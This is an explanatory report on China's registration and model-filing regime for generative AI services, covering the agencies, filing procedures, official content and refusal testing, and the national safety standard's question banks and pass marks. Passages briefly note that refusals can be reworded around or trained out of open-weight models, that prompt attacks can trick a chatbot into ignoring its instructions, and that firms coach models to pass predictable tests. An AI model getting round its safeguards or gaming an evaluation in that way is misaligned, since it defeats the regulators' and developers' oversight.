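# China's AI registry and model filing: rules, practice, and what regulators know before a model is released

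## The rules, the agencies and the question

Companies in China must file a generative AI service with the state before they offer it to the public. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video, such as a chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing through its provincial offices and central office, and periodically publishes a list of services that have completed it. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the CAC (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had completed application registration, a lighter provincial procedure for products that call a model with its own filing.

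The question is what the state had required, seen and tested by the time each of those models reached the public. These need separate answers because a regulator can require a test and never look at the results, or read a developer's results without running any test itself. The difference matters most for abilities that could do serious harm, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen, because a government might want to know about those before anyone outside the company can use the model. The regulations are public, but much of the process is not, and what officials do with a model during the filing has to be pieced together from lawyers, developers and the press.

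### Four sets of rules

The filing grew out of controls on social media. On 30 November 2018, rules took effect for online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase that later regulations kept. They mainly targeted forums, microblogs, chat groups and livestreams. Creemers (2018), in *Translation*, describes the rules as adding no new limits on what people may post, only more self-inspection. A company assesses its own security, or hires someone to do it, and must submit a report before it puts a new service or a significant new technology online. If something later triggers an assessment, such as a jump in the number of users, the company has 30 working days to submit the report. The assessment covers identity checks, logs, the handling of unlawful posts and arrangements for helping the police, but not what the software can do.

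The recommendation algorithm provisions followed on 1 March 2022 and created the algorithm registry. They cover software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates information for users. Article 24 requires a provider with public opinion attributes to file within 10 working days of starting the service (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*), so on paper, algorithm filing happens after launch. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a number if the papers are complete.

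The registry also gave officials only a partial view. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) compared the registry's user manual with the first public entries. The entries were usually a single page long, and so general that an outsider could more or less have guessed them. In the non-public part of the filing, companies had to name each training dataset, give its source, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du concluded that the state apparently did not get the code, although some observers had assumed it would.

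The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, extended the filing duty to software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. Deep synthesis is the official term for these techniques, which include deepfakes. AGORA's text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) sets no filing deadline of its own. A new product with public opinion attributes also needs a security assessment. The filing duty applies to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Baidu's ERNIE model has two filings for this reason, one for the consumer app and one for business products.

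After ChatGPT's release, the CAC and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures, the main regulation on generative AI, on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The measures took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including through APIs, but not companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. An earlier, much stricter draft would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, a standard that is effectively impossible to meet, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final text requires developers only to take effective measures to improve their data.

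The Interim Measures contain no filing date. Article 17 refers instead to the older rules, with odd results.

China has kept adding to this system since. Rules from five agencies on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026), and the CAC's list for September and October already includes one such service. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm and deep synthesis filings and closed the old algorithm filing system, according to 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

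### Article 17 and public opinion attributes

The whole arrangement depends on Article 17, which is only one sentence long. In AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it applies to generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" ("properties" and "attributes" translate the same Chinese word). Providers of such services must "carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions.

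The Interim Measures do not define public opinion attributes. The closest thing to a definition is Article 2 of the 2018 rules, which lists services such as forums, blogs and short videos and ends with a catch-all for others that give the public a channel for opinion or could incite people to particular activities. Chatbots are not on the list, so they can only fall under the catch-all, which officials seem to interpret broadly. Bit Wise, who spoke to several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that the requirement generally applies to all public-facing generative AI, and heard anecdotes of it being applied to products for business customers too.

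However broadly it is read, the phrase is about influence on an audience. It clearly covers a mediocre chatbot with a million users, but not a model that is very good at breaking into computers and that its developer uses only in-house. On the wording of Article 17, a model's skill in biology or hacking does not affect who must file.

The two duties also have different deadlines. The security report is due before launch if the "relevant state provisions" are the 2018 rules, which is the natural reading. The algorithm filing is due within 10 working days after launch. The written rules therefore suggest that a company assesses itself, launches, and then registers. But according to the lawyers in Bit Wise's study, the CAC set up a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI alongside the algorithm filing. In this procedure, called the model filing, the authorities test the model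 before its public release. The Interim Measures don't describe it. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### Who does what

The CAC is the agency that matters for a launch. Developers apply through the office in their province. According to the notice from 国家网信办, only the central CAC can complete a model filing, while provincial offices handle application registrations themselves. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the agency began as a manager of internet content and became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese leaders worried that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes would weaken the party's hold on information. That history partly explains why the test for filing is about public opinion.

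TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns the regulations into technical detail, and developers use its documents to find out how to test a model. It is formally a standards body, but the Carnegie Endowment describes it as associated with the CAC. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the Interim Measures, after the CAC. The order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in Chinese government, and Carnegie takes this one as evidence that growth had become more important relative to control.

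The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications and the technology industry, co-signed the 2022 provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures, but it has no visible role in approving filings. State work on model testing is under way in its field. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address data leaks and hallucinations, among other risks.

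The police have a firmer legal basis for their role. Under the 2018 rules, companies send their security reports to both the public security organs and the CAC's local offices, and either can order a fresh assessment or inspect the premises. In 2026 the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security organised inspections of AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. The bureau wrote in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), carried by 每日经济新闻 on 6 December, that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove safety. It said most operators still focused their safeguards on getting models to say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and the use of data. The bureau does not run the filing, so it had little reason to overstate its value, but the warning is still significant because it comes from a Chinese state body and is backed by inspections.

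The rules give state security organs, which handle intelligence and counter-espionage, only a marginal role. The 2018 assessment covers whether a company has arrangements for giving them technical help. They did not sign the Interim Measures, and Article 16 does not list them among the departments with supervisory duties.

The Ministry of Commerce did not sign either. It handles exports under the Foreign Trade Law, as its spokesperson explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). In a joint announcement with the science ministry on 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and ordered companies to register any transfer of them abroad in the meantime (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities,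 according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

Here, unlike in Article 17, a dangerous ability helps decide who must report. But the requirement applies to transfers out of China, not to domestic launches. The registration mainly covers the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) does not list test results among the items.

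### What binds a developer and what does not

The Interim Measures and the provisions of 2022 and 2023 are binding. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the deep synthesis provisions as a departmental rule, a regulation that ministries and agencies issue under national laws. The other two belong to the same class. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Assessment of Internet-based information services* (2018) labels the 2018 rules only "government policy" and lists them as still valid.

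A company that fails to make its algorithm filing risks a warning, and a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can also suspend a service in serious cases, which is presumably a bigger worry for the owner of a popular chatbot. Article 19 also requires providers to cooperate with inspectors, who can ask them to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms and to give "necessary" technical help. An inspector could probably read this broadly enough to include the results of a test for hacking ability, but the article does not mention them.

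The safety standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended national standard (the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended") that succeeded a 2024 TC260 technical document. A company does not break the law simply by departing from it. But the company must satisfy the CAC before it can launch, and the standard sets out how to test a model and what counts as a pass. A developer that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator some other way. The standard therefore seems close to compulsory for anyone who needs a model filing, though this is an inference from how the process works.

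TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has the least legal force of the three. It sets out which risks deserve attention and how companies might respond, but imposes no duties or penalties. A risk can therefore be prominent in official Chinese writing on AI even though no developer is required to test for it.

### Three kinds of test

"Safety testing" can mean quite different things. A content test checks whether a model's answers break the rules on permitted content. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot about the status of Taiwan and check the answer against the ban on inciting separatism in Article 4 of the Interim Measures.

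A refusal test checks whether a model declines requests it should decline. For example, a tester asks how to make a nerve agent, and the model passes if it refuses.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone trying to do serious harm. Testers might give the model the source code of a program with a flaw they already know about, let it use ordinary hacking tools, and record whether it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it.

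A pass on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a capable model has been trained to refuse every request to write malware. It may still have the skill, and a user who finds the right rewording can get at it. If the developer has released open weights (the model's parameters, for anyone to download, run and modify), a user can also train the refusals away. A much weaker model might comply with the same request but produce code that does not run. It would fail the refusal test, yet it is the less dangerous of the two. Content tests are even weaker evidence of what a model can do, since a politically acceptable answer can contain a working exploit. Likewise, an evaluator who establishes that a model cannot exploit software flaws has learned nothing about its answers on Taiwan.

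Refusals also make capability harder to measure. A model that will not do a task can look much like one that cannot, so a serious evaluation has to get past the refusals, for instance by using a version of the model without the safety training. A tester with an ordinary user account may be unable to do that. Bit Wise reports that companies give the provincial authorities test accounts during a model filing, but it found no official information on what the testers then try. The insiders in the study all agreed that content came first.

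## How a generative AI service gets through filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. It will normally consult the CAC's Zhejiang office, make an algorithm filing, apply for a model filing and let officials try the chatbot. Then it waits for the central CAC to add the service to the public list.

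No single public checklist covers the process in every province, according to Sabio's guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, last updated in August 2026. Bit Wise's 2024 account is still the most careful. Newer details come from Sabio, a second commercial guide, and lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners. Both guides' publishers sell help with filing, so they have some reason to make it look slow and complicated.

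### From the first conversation to the public list

The first step is an informal talk with the provincial office. No regulation requires it, but companies always do it before they apply, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, the second of the commercial guides. Officials explain which documents they want, point out likely problems and estimate how long the review will take. These talks add one to three months before the formal application. The applicant must be a company registered in mainland China. A foreign firm can apply through a Chinese subsidiary, but not through a representative office.

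The company completes the algorithm filing next, or at the same time. It describes the algorithm's inputs, operation and outputs, and adds the dataset details and self-assessment that the registry has required since 2022. The lawyers in Bit Wise's study considered this step fairly easy and largely a formality.

Accounts differ on how the algorithm filing relates to the model filing. According to Bit Wise, a company usually makes the algorithm filing first, and the authorities then ask for a model filing if the product is open to the public. But some of the study's sources said that companies start the model filing themselves. Sabio advises preparing the two in parallel. In the Fangda chapter of *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write that the generative part of a product needs a model filing and any search or ranking algorithm in it needs an algorithm filing. On that reading,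 a plain chatbot might need only the model filing, though a cautious company would make both.

Many more products go through the easy algorithm filing than the hard generative AI filing. In April 2025, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 deep synthesis algorithm filings and 505 records for generative AI services. The 505 probably include some application registrations, since the CAC's total of filed services was 302 in December 2024. These counts fit Bit Wise's finding that for many products the process ends with the algorithm filing.

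For the model filing, the Hangzhou company submits a much larger package to the Zhejiang office. Tech Jacks Solutions says the initial provincial review takes 10 working days. The office then forwards the application to the central CAC, which does the most detailed technical evaluation and may ask for more documents or explanations. In 2024, some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded the documents. Both may have been true in different provinces.

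Once the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number made up of a place, the model's name and a date. For example, the number for a mathematics model from the education company TAL is Beijing-MathGPT-20231016. Provincial offices announce new filings on their WeChat accounts, and the central CAC compiles them into its periodic list. The company must then show the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page, a requirement the CAC repeated in its notice of November 2026.

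The public learns very little from the listing. Trivium China gathered everything the CAC had released about each product: a number, an approval date, the product's name, its owner and province, whether it is for businesses or consumers, where users can find it and sometimes a very brief description. The released information does not include test results.

Estimates of how long filing takes vary. Tech Jacks Solutions gives three to six months for the model filing, on top of the consultation, so a slow case could take nine. Beijing city officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that their average had fallen to two months, which they linked to one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, because Beijing could be counting only from the day it accepts a complete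 application. Beijing is also proud of its 216 filed models and has reason to quote a low number, just as a consultant has reason to quote a high one.

### What the application contains

Bit Wise lists five attachments to a model filing: a security self-assessment report, a service agreement, rules for annotating data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The commercial guides add an application form, separate sets of questions for refusal tests, and a lot of information about the model and its training data. The CAC has not explained how its reviewers use these documents, so the right-hand column of the table below is an inference from their contents.

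| Document or information | Contents | What an official could learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Application form and service description | The company, the people responsible, intended users and uses, hosting | Who will use it and for what |
| Model description | Architecture, version, any base model, training and fine-tuning methods, computing resources | How the company built it and, for a specialist, roughly how capable it is likely to be |
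| Training data records | Sources, types, languages and scale of the data, with licences and contracts | What it learned from, possibly including how much computer code or scientific text |
| Data annotation rules | How staff label data and check the labels | What behaviour the company tried to teach it |
| Security self-assessment report | The company's own test results and a description of its safeguards | How it did on the tests the company chose or had to run |
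| Test questions, including refusal sets | The questions behind those results | What the company looked for and, by omission, what it did not |
| Keyword blocking list | Words and phrases that the service filters | Almost nothing, since the list belongs to the filter around the model |
| Service agreement | Terms for users | Nothing |

This is far more than companies submitted for the algorithm registry in 2022. Yin and colleagues say that developers must disclose "the core aspects" of a public-facing AI system across the two filings, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and content moderation. An official who read the whole file carefully would know a lot about how the company made the chatbot and keeps its answers within the rules.

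The file contains much less about what the model can do. The most relevant part is the model description, because a specialist who knows the architecture, the base model and the amount of computing power can make a reasonable guess at a model's general ability. But neither guide mentions a requirement to measure particular skills, such as writing an exploit.

Sabio's summary of the self-assessment includes "prompt attacks" and "vulnerability testing", and Yin and colleagues list a cybersecurity assessment. These terms can mislead because they concern attacks on the model or the service, such as a user tricking a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. A model could do very well on these tests and still be good at breaking into other people's computers.

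Most of the file is also self-reported. The company chooses how to describe its methods. It must meet requirements for how it builds its question banks and what scores it gets, but at this stage it runs the tests and reports the scores itself.

### When application registration is enough

Suppose a second company, in Chengdu, builds a homework helper on the Hangzhou company's model. It sends pupils' questions to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and shows the answers in its own app. This company needs only an application registration, because the model's filing is already complete. The registration goes no further than the provincial office and requires simpler paperwork. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that it takes two to three months.

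Whether a service needs only registration or a full model filing depends mostly on who controls the model. According to Sabio, the Chengdu company can write its own instructions for the model and still qualify for registration. It can often let the model search a collection of textbooks too, depending on the technical set-up and the local office. It will probably need a full filing if it changes the model's weights, merges the model with another or substantially alters its safety layer. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers will probably need a full filing too, even if it changes nothing.

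An app that calls a foreign model without a Chinese filing generally cannot use the lighter route. Yin and colleagues add that the CAC tends to be more cautious with any product that relies on foreign services or infrastructure, because these are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls on prohibited content. The easiest way for a foreign company to enter the market is therefore usually to build on a Chinese model that has already completed filing.

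The Sichuan office learns about the app from its registration, but hardly anything about the model. The company is still responsible for its interface, content controls, privacy practices and complaints channel, but officials have to rely on the model's earlier filing for any question about the model itself. This is sensible enough if the first review was thorough, but any problem it missed can affect every app built on the model, and officials are unlikely to find it when they register those apps.

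### The tests officials run themselves

A model filing consists of the company's papers and testing by officials, who use accounts that the company gives them. Sabio advises applicants to keep these accounts stable, open every relevant function to the testers and have a technical contact ready to answer questions.

In Sabio's experience, a common cause of delay is that the product doesn't match the company's documents. For example, testers may find that a safeguard described in the self-assessment is missing or ineffective. The live test therefore checks the company's claims independently, but it would not reveal an ability the company never mentioned unless a tester looked for it.

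If the answers are not good enough, the company adjusts the model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), and submits it again. Bit Wise found that this can take several rounds, continuing until the CAC is satisfied with the model's behaviour.

It is not clear who does the testing. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced it to third-party agencies, but the study could not establish which ones. Other agencies work for the developers and prepare their chatbots for the official test, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Their existence suggests that the test is predictable enough to prepare for, and that a pass partly reflects good preparation.

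The best-known description of a test is in a Financial Times article of 17 July 2024, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. The newspaper reported that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others take part in a review. Officials put batches of questions to each model, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team "sat in our conference room to do the audit". The company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so its staff asked people at other firms what to do. After "a bit of guessing and adjusting", it passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

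Other outlets soon repeated the story. Davies retold the failure and the guessing in *Communist AI?*. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* noted that the review also covered training data and safety procedures. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* says the CAC team monitored the company's meetings, apparently a garbled version of the remark about the conference room.

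These accounts all go back to one newspaper article, so they don't confirm each other, and the story of the failed test comes from one unnamed employee. The lawyers' interviews are better support because they took place before the article appeared and describe the same pattern of testing, adjusting and testing again. The detail about the missing explanation has no similar support. It is plausible because explaining exactly which answers were wrong would make the next round easy to game. The explanation may also have been missing just because the procedure was new and not yet run well.

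No official list of tests is public. Accounts published since Bit Wise's interviews also suggest that the tests focus mainly on content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes specialised CAC teams whose audits concentrated on whether models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. Tech Jacks Solutions says reviewers who send an application back often complain that the keyword list is too thin, particularly on politics. The tests also check that a model refuses the questions it should and doesn't refuse too many others. Staff at firms that help with filings told the Financial Times that the CAC had limited how many questions a model may decline, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

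None of these accounts mentions a tester asking a model to break into a practice network, or measuring how much it could help someone grow a pathogen. This is only weak evidence that such tests never happen, because the accounts come from a small number of people and mostly date from 2024, and nobody has published the instructions that the outside agencies follow. But if these tests were a routine part of filing, at least one of the lawyers or consultants would probably have warned clients to prepare for them.

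### Registration or licence?

The 2022 provisions allow the Hangzhou company to launch first and submit its algorithm filing within 10 working days of launch. In practice, it waits months to launch a finished product. Two well-known scholars of Chinese AI policy have reached nearly opposite conclusions about what kind of system this is.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules do more to enable the industry than outsiders think, and offer the Chinese public little protection. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and don't need a licence before they launch.

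China has a long tradition of registers, for everything from construction projects to published books, and in most cases they simply create a record, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). The algorithm registry began that way. But when generative AI arrived in 2023, Sheehan writes, regulators started to treat registration more like licensing, withholding their acceptance until they felt satisfied that a model was safe. At first they did this through informal back-and-forth with each company, and written test criteria came later.

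The difference between a register and a licence matters for dangerous capabilities as well as for censorship. The state can use a register to learn which models exist, but a licence also lets it stop one. A government that can keep a chatbot offline because of its answers on Taiwan could also keep one offline because it is good at hacking, if the government knew that it was.

The interviews from April to June 2024 mostly support Sheehan. The lawyers described officials who use the product before launch, ask for changes and can keep it offline until the changes are made. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, recalls that some firms waited several months for approval, while others moved from generative AI into industrial applications after seeing the requirements. This behaviour also suggests that filing involves more than sending in a form after launch,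 because companies do not usually give up a line of business over such a form.

This evidence warrants caution. Bit Wise draws on interviews with only "several" unnamed lawyers, and it thanks Sheehan, a party to the dispute it is best placed to settle, for comments on a draft. The sources also contradicted one another on some points, and procedures were changing so quickly that one company's experience might not apply to another three months later.

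Zhang's reading also has some support. The algorithm filing is close to a formality, and some of the lawyers she relied on may have had this in mind. The regulations do not provide for a licence. Even in its November 2026 notice, the CAC says only that providers can complete filing or registration through their local office, not that they must do so before launch. But it also calls the number for registered applications a "launch number" (上线编号), which suggests that companies are expected to get it before they launch.

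Sheehan better describes how model filing works in practice, while Zhang is closer to what the law says. Filing has the main effect of a licence but lacks the usual procedure. There is no guaranteed timetable, and the CAC does not seem to issue formal refusals, so a company that has waited for half a year presumably has no decision to challenge.

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the CAC still delays services, but for less time. Singer and Sheehan saw a slight easing over the two years to mid-2025, and thought the authorities had become more confident in companies' ability to control their models. They also suggested that officials may now see chatbots as less of a threat than social media, since a chatbot's politically unacceptable answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a post can reach millions.

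In 2022, ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sheehan's 2024 paper. In June 2026, Sheehan wrote that years of designing test procedures and reviewing the results had given regulators a much better grasp of the technology and made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". He still describes extensive testing before release as a requirement.

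In a recent example, the CAC announced in July 2026 that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed registration for use on iPhones in China. Sellers (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, writes that this cleared the way for a launch customers had long expected. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, treats the registration as an approval and reports that Apple will work with Baidu and Alibaba. The news coverage suggests that Apple could not simply have launched the service and filed 10 working days later.

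The CAC does not seem to have adopted the risk-based filing system that the lawyers expected in 2024. One of them told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering putting only high-risk models through the full process. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce the cost to companies. Application registration does reduce the CAC's workload somewhat, but it separates products by whose model they use rather than by how dangerous the model might be. The 2026 guides describe no tier for more capable or riskier models.

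### The counts, and the failures nobody sees

The CAC's list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 188 by August 2024, according to a CAC report summarised in Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Bit Wise gives 190 for August. Growth then accelerated. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings and 330 new application registrations during 2025.

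The next year began slowly, with 48 filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). But the CAC added 124 services in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 133 in September and October.

| Total by the end of | Services with a model filing | Registered applications | Source |
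|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | not given | Cui |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed a model filing, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, by 520 in the same period, and 224 of those came in September and October.

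These figures count services, many of which are probably built on similar models. A writer for Trivium China suspected in 2025 that most of the registered "large models" were lightly fine-tuned copies of well-known ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. At the time, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries across the two registries, and DeepSeek had three.

The pace of filing affects how closely anyone can examine each model. In September and October 2026 the CAC completed more than two model filings a day, weekends included. In 2024, when the total was still below 200, it was already having trouble keeping up. Since then it must have found more staff, relied more on outside testers, automated part of the work or spent less time on each application. The published accounts don't make clear which. A question-and-answer test on content is fairly easy to automate, but seriously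 testing how far a model could get with a cyberattack takes specialists, and testing two models a day would take many of them.

Nobody outside the process can calculate a pass rate, because the government publishes only the successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. A company that does not pass changes its model and tries again, and some companies repeat this for a long time. Tech Jacks Solutions knows of no publicly disclosed denial and tells clients to expect rounds of feedback instead. Some applications presumably end earlier, when an official in the informal consultation tells a company that it isn't ready.

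The closest figure to a failure rate is an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, which Bit Wise cites. In May 2024, 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed registration. The rest had not necessarily been rejected. For example, academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

The list doesn't show whether the CAC has ever held back a model because of its capabilities. A company that withdrew a model after officials worried about its skill in biology would look the same on the list as one that never applied.

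### Launching without a filing

The fines in the 2022 provisions are small, so the more serious risk for a company that skips the process is losing the service. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. Sabio lists the possible consequences as a summons to meet the regulator, warnings, orders to fix the problem, suspension of the AI function, and removal of the app or website.

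In 2026 the CAC made missing filings and registrations one of the targets of a national campaign against abuses of AI. In the campaign's first phase it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所 in its July 2026 newsletter *人工智能月刊*. The newsletter's summary gives no figure for unfiled products. Fewer than 1,600 services and applications had completed filing or registration by the end of June, so most of the 14,000 had probably done neither, though some may not have needed to.

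Yin and colleagues mention that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, is facing criminal prosecution. The case concerns pornographic content that the AI generated, not a missing filing.

App stores now check that services comply before listing them, according to the same lawyers. AI companions, which imitate a human friend or partner, must undergo a further security assessment by the CAC when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users.

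## The tests a developer must run on its own model

Before the Hangzhou company applies for its model filing, it has to test the model and write up the results in its security self-assessment report. The instructions are in the safety standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. TC260 administers the standard. The drafters included state laboratories, universities, a research institute of the police ministry, and many of the companies that have to run the tests, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

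The main text of the standard covers training data, the model and the safeguards around the service, such as complaints channels and protections for children. Appendix A lists 31 risks, and Appendix B explains how to check each requirement. Both appendices are labelled "for reference", so the numbers in the standard don't all have the same formal weight. The 90 per cent pass mark for the content test is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks for the refusal tests appear only in Appendix B.

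### The 31 risks

The company checks its training data and the model's answers for the 31 risks, which fall into five groups. Appendix B sets a minimum number of content questions for each risk and, for some risks, minimums for refusal questions and blocked keywords. Multiplying these minimums by the number of risks in each group gives the totals below.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Content questions | Questions to refuse | Keywords |
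|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 450 | 180 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 | none | none |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 | none | none |
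| Failures in services with special safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example from a medical chatbot | 40 | none | none |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 340 | 2,500 |

The company needs at least 2,000 content questions and can choose the subjects of 870 of them. It also chooses the subjects of 160 of the 500 questions the model should refuse and 7,500 of the 10,000 keywords.

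The first two groups account for three quarters of the prescribed content questions and all of the prescribed refusal questions and keywords. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise based on the May 2024 draft, concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line". That seems right about the priorities, but the first group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which governments and companies elsewhere try to keep out of chatbots too. Discrimination gets slightly more content questions than the first group, but only because the list divides it into nine risks and the first group into eight.

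### Cleaning the data and writing the questions

The company first tests its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, it samples the content and must leave the source out if more than 5 per cent is "illegal and unhealthy". This mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company samples again after collecting, with the same limit, and filters all the data before training.

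People must review at least 4,000 random items of each type of training data (text, images, audio or video) and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data and find at least 98 per cent acceptable. The company must also keep licences, contracts and collection records. It must combine any foreign data with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard gives no figure.

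These checks remove material that the authorities don't want a model to repeat. They probably have little effect on the model's technical skill. A large collection of programming manuals and public reports on software flaws would probably pass the checks, and a model could learn a lot about hacking from it.

The company must keep at least 10,000 entries in its keyword library and update it at least once a week. It uses the library to filter training data, and later to detect forbidden subjects in users' messages and the model's answers. It must also update its question banks at least once a month, a requirement Bit Wise attributes to changing censorship directives.

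The largest question bank contains the content questions, which must cover every language and every kind of output that the service offers. The company must also write procedures for deciding whether an answer contains each of the 31 risks. The company writes the questions itself and tests the model on a sample of them. Telecom Live calls this a "2,000-question exam", but the state does not set a fixed list of questions.

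The company writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each for the refusal tests. One contains questions that the model should refuse, such as a request for a leaflet inciting separatism. The other contains questions that it should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

There is an exception for specialised models. A maths tutor doesn't have to answer questions about history, so the company can leave history questions out of the second bank. But it must then include history among the subjects the tutor should refuse.

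### A worked example

Suppose the Hangzhou company has written exactly 2,000 content questions. It draws 1,000 of them at random, puts them to the model, and has its staff grade the answers. Then it draws another 1,000 and grades the answers with software. In each round, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so the model can give no more than 100 bad answers. The company has to grade the model's output before any filter has changed it, so a keyword filter can't help a bad model pass.

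The staff find 60 bad answers, a pass rate of 94 per cent. The software finds 75, a pass rate of 92.5 per cent. For the refusal tests, the company draws 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 285 questions from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. It refuses 291 from the first and 9 from the second, so it passes these tests too.

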